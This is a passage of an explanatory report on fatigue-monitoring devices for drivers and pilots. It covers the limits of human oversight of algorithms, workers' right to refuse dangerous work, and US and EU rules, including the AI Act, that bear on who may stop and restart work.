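*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some preserve an official's discretion, and others require the official's involvement to be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues from the experimental evidence that people are poor at telling which outputs to overrule, and doubts that they notice failing devices well enough to justify relying on them.

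If that is right, human oversight can do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will check it, and the check creates a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who approved the output.

Workload makes rubber-stamping more likely. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Green telling the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. A supervisor who signs on forty drivers in half an hour has 45 seconds for each, which is enough to read a score but hardly enough to ask about sleep.

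Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. At a private mine, a safety committee with worker members could play much the same role as the public. The committee could ask the mine to test its supervisors on practice cases with wrong scores before relying on them to catch real errors.

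The comparison between caseworkers and supervisors is weaker because a caseworker who checks an algorithm often has only the file the algorithm used, while a supervisor can get new information by phoning the driver. If the supervisor never calls, the check may amount to automatic approval of the system's decision.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the broadest test of whether people and AI work better together. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two combined. On average, the combination performed about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be "quite a bit better".

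The result depended on the task and on whether people or the AI did it better. Combinations did worse than the better of the two alone mainly in tasks that involved making decisions. They did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI when it outperformed people. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In another, on pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. The people who knew more about birds could apparently tell when to ignore the AI.

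A camera detects that a driver's eyes closed for two seconds better than the driver does, so letting the driver overrule the camera will probably make decisions worse. But a driver who knows they woke at seven may judge tonight's fatigue better than a roster model that assumes average sleep. In that case, Vaccaro and colleagues give some reason to expect the driver and the model together to do better than the model alone.

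Their comparison is also demanding. The combinations did beat people working alone, on average, so a mine with no fatigue monitoring could still gain from giving supervisors a device. To do better still by relying on the supervisors or the device alone, the mine would have to know which is more accurate, and few mines do.

Later medical research points to a way of combining people and AI that avoids some of these losses. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, researchers analysed more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different mistakes. The researchers combined separate answers from people and models, so no doctor had to decide whether to believe an AI's answer.

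This study tested a different way of combining answers than the meta-analysis did, so it is not a direct reply. But it suggests that a company should collect the worker's report and the device's reading separately, then apply a fixed rule, instead of asking a busy supervisor to judge between them. The benefit depends on the two making different mistakes, which is doubtful if the developer trained the device on workers' own ratings.

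### Someone to answer for the outcome

If a tired driver kills somebody, a court can ask the supervisor, but not a camera, why the driver was on the road. People who expect to have to explain a decision might also take more care over it, although making pilots accountable had no significant effect in the experiment described earlier.

The person responsible for the decision usually has production targets too. A supervisor who loses a bonus for every parked truck is unlikely to question a low fatigue score. Green's point about blame also applies, because a supervisor with forty drivers, no spare staff and a score of unknown accuracy may be blamed for a crash they could do little to prevent, since they signed the form.

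The pressure would remain without a supervisor, because somebody still chooses the score at which work stops. Pacific National's managers had accepted a score of 80 for lone drivers but could not show how they arrived at it. A fully automatic system hides this choice in a settings menu. It seems fairer to hold each person responsible for what they control. The manufacturer should answer for the published miss rate, senior managers for the score limit and the number of spare drivers, and the supervisor for whether they asked the driver any questions.

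### A worker's claim to refuse danger

The driver at Jumperkine died in the cab, while the planner was elsewhere. On this argument, a worker has a claim to refuse a serious danger to their own life even if the software is more accurate than they are on average. Even with better statistics about drivers in general, a manager has no right to force an exhausted person to drive.

An employer could reply that nobody can verify exhaustion, and that one pilot's refusal may strand a planeload of passengers. Some workers will misuse the right to refuse. That is a reason to review a worker's pattern of reports later, perhaps with a doctor, but hardly a reason to overrule them at the time, when the employer can't tell an honest report from a false one.

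The claim covers a worker's decision to stop but not a decision to carry on, because a haul-truck driver who insists on finishing the shift also risks other people's lives. It is therefore consistent to accept a driver's "I am too tired" as final while letting a camera's reading override "I am fine". The right to stop is also of little use to a worker who can't afford to lose the night's pay.

### When there is no time to ask

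All these arguments depend on somebody having time to think, and a driver in a microsleep has none. If a control room needs three minutes to watch the video and make a phone call, a truck at 100 km/h travels five kilometres in that time. The seat therefore has to vibrate at once, without anyone's approval.

This rules out having a person approve an alarm before it sounds. It doesn't settle what should happen once the truck is parked and there is time for a conversation. It is also unclear whether the device should be able to stop the vehicle itself. The vigilance device at Jumperkine could stop the train, and braking a train on an empty line is fairly safe. Braking a truck hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause the crash the device was meant to prevent, and an aircraft can't stop in flight.

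### Whether monitoring distracts from hours and staffing

A more basic objection is that companies argue about the last check before a crash because it is cheaper than dealing with why people are tired. Safety specialists rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", which puts removing a hazard first and warning people about it much lower. The ILO wants employers to follow this order when they adopt digital technology. A roster with fewer consecutive nights removes some of the fatigue that a camera would only detect.

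In the invented mine used earlier to calculate error rates, the device missed ten of the fifty tired workers. If a better roster cut the fifty to thirty, the same device would miss six. To get the same result without changing the roster, the mine would need a device that catches 88 per cent of tired workers instead of 80. Fifty tired people would still start work, and the device would have to catch most of them while they were driving.

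The camera may still be the cheaper option, because it costs far less than an extra driver. Monitoring can also lead to better rosters, as it did at the Australian company that gave a driver a later start. Even with a generous roster, a driver can be tired after a bad night with a sick child. It is hard to tell how often companies substitute devices for staff, because the studies of working fleets didn't measure it. Counting the roster changes that followed a company's alarms would be a simple way to check whether it does this. If a mine has had two years of alarms between three and five in the morning and hasn't changed its night shifts, it is probably using the cameras as a substitute.

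### American rules for pilots and truck drivers

American law gives a pilot's report of fatigue more force than a truck driver's. Section 117.5 of the Federal Aviation Regulations, which covers passenger airlines, bars an airline from letting a pilot continue a duty period after the pilot reports being too fatigued. An airline also can't assign a duty to a pilot who arrives too tired to perform it safely.

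The report alone triggers the ban on continuing, even if the airline disagrees with it or a roster model gives a low score. If, partway through a duty, an airline gave an American pilot the reply BALPA describes and then let the pilot fly on, it would break the rule.

The same section requires each pilot to state before a flight that they are fit for duty. This makes it harder to keep quiet about fatigue, but a pilot who fears the consequences of reporting it may sign anyway and then share the blame if something goes wrong. The section doesn't cover pay or sick leave, so it would not prevent sick-leave deductions like those Air India's pilots complain about.

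Under section 392.3 of the federal motor carrier rules, whether someone may drive a truck or bus depends on their actual condition. Drivers may not drive while fatigue, illness or anything else makes them so impaired, or so likely to become impaired, that driving is unsafe. The company may not require or permit them to do so either. The only exception is a grave emergency in which stopping would be more dangerous, when the driver may continue only to the nearest safe place.

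Neither the driver's word nor a device's reading settles whether a driver is impaired. A company that lets a driver continue after an alarm because the driver said "I am fine" could still be breaking the rule. A truck driver who refuses to drive has weaker legal protection than a pilot who refuses to fly. Federal law protects drivers from dismissal for refusing to break a safety rule, but a driver who relies on it may have to show that driving would actually have been unsafe. The company could use a low fatigue score as evidence against the driver, who could respond with a record of how long they had been awake.

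### The right to leave dangerous work

Workers without a special rule for their industry rely on general safety law. The ILO's Occupational Safety and Health Convention of 1981 protects people who leave work they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health. The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety protects those who leave when danger is serious, imminent and unavoidable. In the United States, workers who refuse a task are protected only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury, have no reasonable alternative and have too little time to call in an inspector. They must also have asked the employer to fix the problem, if possible.

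These rules suit a hazard like a leaking gas pipe better than a tired operator. Fatigue raises the chance of an accident, but an accident remains unlikely. In the earlier calculation, dangerous fatigue added only 1 in 250 to a driver's chance of an accident during the shift, and a court might not consider that danger imminent. An employer could also argue that the worker caused the danger by going to bed late.

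Under the ILO and American rules, protection depends on whether the worker's fear was reasonable, so a worker who turns out to have been wrong can still be protected. An employer might argue that the fear was unreasonable because the worker's fatigue-monitoring headband gave no warning. This argument would be weak unless the employer could show that the headband rarely misses tired people.

### Fatigue detection and the EU's ban on emotion recognition

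Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as facial expressions, unless they serve medical or safety purposes. The ban does not cover fatigue detection because the Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, like pain. For example, the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* do not count a system as emotion recognition if it infers a pilot's or driver's fatigue in order to alert them and suggest breaks.

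Products that detect more than fatigue are harder to classify. According to the Commission, an employer may not measure workers' boredom or stress-related anxiety unless a lack of concentration or high stress would be specifically dangerous, such as around dangerous machines or chemicals. A cab camera that measures only eyelid closure is outside the ban, but if the manufacturer adds a score for frustration, the employer needs the safety exception, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The use must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and the employer must consider less intrusive alternatives. The employer can't reuse the data for another purpose, such as judging performance.

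Oddly, that last restriction doesn't apply to a plain fatigue camera, which doesn't need the exception and so isn't bound by its conditions. An employer who wanted to use a year of fatigue alarms to choose whom to dismiss would have to look mainly to data protection and employment law to find out whether this was legal.

*The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025) points out that the guidelines are non-binding. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that each case needs its own assessment.

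EU-OSHA's discussion paper *Enhancing worker health and safety through AI-driven systems* (April 2026) warns employers that complying with the AI Act does not by itself make a system lawful at work, because other EU and national laws still apply. Marassi worked on the research for it. *AI Act & AI Systems for Occupational Health and Safety*, from her institute, The Hague University of Applied Sciences, describes the line between a permitted safety tool and banned surveillance as often "razor-thin".

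### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the consolidated text. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

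The requirement for authority is probably the most useful part, because a supervisor who knows a score is wrong but can't overrule it can't act as a safeguard. The part about automation bias may achieve less. A manufacturer might try to satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, and in Skitka's experiment even students who had learned about the bias followed many wrong instructions.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as some employment software, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design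 later changes significantly. A mine that buys a headband in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying.

Article 14 may not cover some fatigue monitoring. The Act's list of high-risk employment software includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour or allocate tasks according to personal traits, which could describe a fatigue camera. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which interpret the list. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* suggests that the draft treats monitoring for health and safety separately from monitoring that pushes people to produce more. If the final version keeps that distinction, many fatigue systems could avoid the high-risk class. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that under the draft,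 human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, so an employer can't avoid the class simply by having a supervisor approve each output.

Most of the AI Act's duties, including Article 14, do not apply directly to cameras built into road vehicles. The EU must instead add similar requirements to its vehicle rules. The 2026 regulation extended this approach to machinery, which can include a mine's haul trucks. The Commission must add AI requirements that reflect the Act's to the machinery rules, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

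It is also unclear whether the Act covers all roster models. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a model that adds up hours worked with fixed weights may not count as an AI system under the Act. Yet roster scores are the outputs that companies have most clearly used against tired workers.

European Union law already requires every employer that uses an AI system to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The EU weakened this duty in 2026 by dropping the requirement for a sufficient level of knowledge. An hour's training on what a fatigue camera can miss would be a sensible way to comply.

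### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further, but only for people who work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and couriers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems and must give those staff the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding a decision, which addresses a supervisor's fear of blame. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state, or use automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on them.

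Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. These rules make sense for a courier whose account an algorithm has closed, but they are a poor fit for fatigue. If an app automatically logs a driver off after long hours at the wheel, it is unclear whether that counts as a restriction and so needs a human decision. Waiting for a person could leave a sleepy driver on the road. The sensible reading would let the app impose a short rest immediately and require a person to decide on anything longer, but courts may disagree.

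Other employees in the EU have a more general protection under Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A decision that imposes a twenty-minute break probably doesn't count, but one that makes a worker lose a night's wages might.

### Who may stop work and who may restart it

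These laws leave most of the practical details to employers. A workable procedure would let any one of the worker, a colleague, the supervisor or an alarm stop the work, since this misses the fewest tired workers. It would also define what stopping means for each job. A truck driver can pull in at the next safe place, but a train driver may need a relief driver to clear the line, and a pilot in the air has to hand over to the other pilot.

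Restarting should be harder than stopping. If the driver can restart alone, they can cancel an alarm by denying that they are tired, and if the shift supervisor decides, production targets influence the decision. A better choice is a named person who doesn't lose anything when a truck stands still, such as a fatigue officer at another site. After an alarm, that person would let the driver continue only if the driver had slept enough or there was a checkable reason to think the alarm was false. If a worker reports their own fatigue, nobody should be able to order them to restart. They could volunteer to return after resting, and the fatigue officer would then check them.

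Small companies can't afford a fatigue officer, but several could share one they reach by phone. If nobody answers, the truck should stay parked. Without that default, the procedure would fail during the hours when people are most tired.

At the start of a shift, the supervisor would ask when the worker woke up and how much they had slept in the last two days, write down a judgement, and only then look at the fatigue score. The more cautious of the judgement and the score would apply, as in the Australian rail operator's sign-on system. The company would pay for a stopped shift or offer other work, so that workers don't lose pay for answering honestly.

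This would be expensive. At the error rates in the invented mine, forty trucks would have six or seven stops a night, about five of them unnecessary. Most of those stops would have to be short, or the mine would need several spare drivers. A company unwilling to pay for either should admit that it is accepting the risk, and not expect a supervisor to eliminate it.

### What the display should show

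A display that shows the word "fit" or a green light can encourage over-reliance by presenting a narrow measurement as an overall judgment of the person. These invented examples show how different systems could report the same result more accurately.

| System | Misleading display | More honest display |
|---|---|---|
| Roster model | "56: fit for duty" | "Average score for these shifts: 56. This driver's sleep and time of waking: unknown." |
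| Eyelid camera | Green light | "No long eye closures since 01:00. Eyes visible for 46 of the last 60 minutes. Reaction speed: not measured." |
| EEG headband | "Level 2" | "Estimated level 2. Usable signal for 50 of the last 60 minutes. Illness and medication: not measured." |
| Reaction test | "Passed" | "Normal reactions at 21:50. Does not predict alertness at 04:00." |

The display should also show the share of tired workers that the system missed in tests, preferably tests done on night shifts and with people like the one being monitored. If nobody has measured this, the display should read "miss rate unknown". Manufacturers may dislike that, but a supervisor who sees it would at least know not to treat the lack of an alert as proof that a worker is fit to work.

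Better wording will have only a limited effect. The reminder to "Verify" had no effect on Skitka's students, and people stop reading a warning that never changes. The number of missing minutes of video is more likely to get attention because it changes from night to night.

### How to log disagreements

A company that logs disagreements can find out whether its procedure works. Each entry should include what the worker reported, the supervisor's judgement before seeing the score, what the device showed and how much of the time it had a usable signal. It should also record who made the decision, why, and what happened during the rest of the shift. The log should also include rejected reports and a random sample of shifts on which everybody agreed.

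Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Those logs would include the alarms but not what the driver said on the phone. Six months is also short for events as rare as fatigue crashes, so a company would need to keep its own log for several years. Workers' ratings should stay out of disciplinary files, and a committee that includes workers should be able to read the entries with the names removed.

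Suppose the log contains 100 disagreements between workers and the device after a year. In 50 of them, the worker reported fatigue but the device raised no alarm, and supervisors sent 45 of those workers out to drive, citing the device. In the other 50, the device raised an alarm but the worker felt fine, and supervisors sent 45 of those workers out, citing the worker's judgment. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, but together they would suggest that supervisors trusted whichever source supported sending the worker out.
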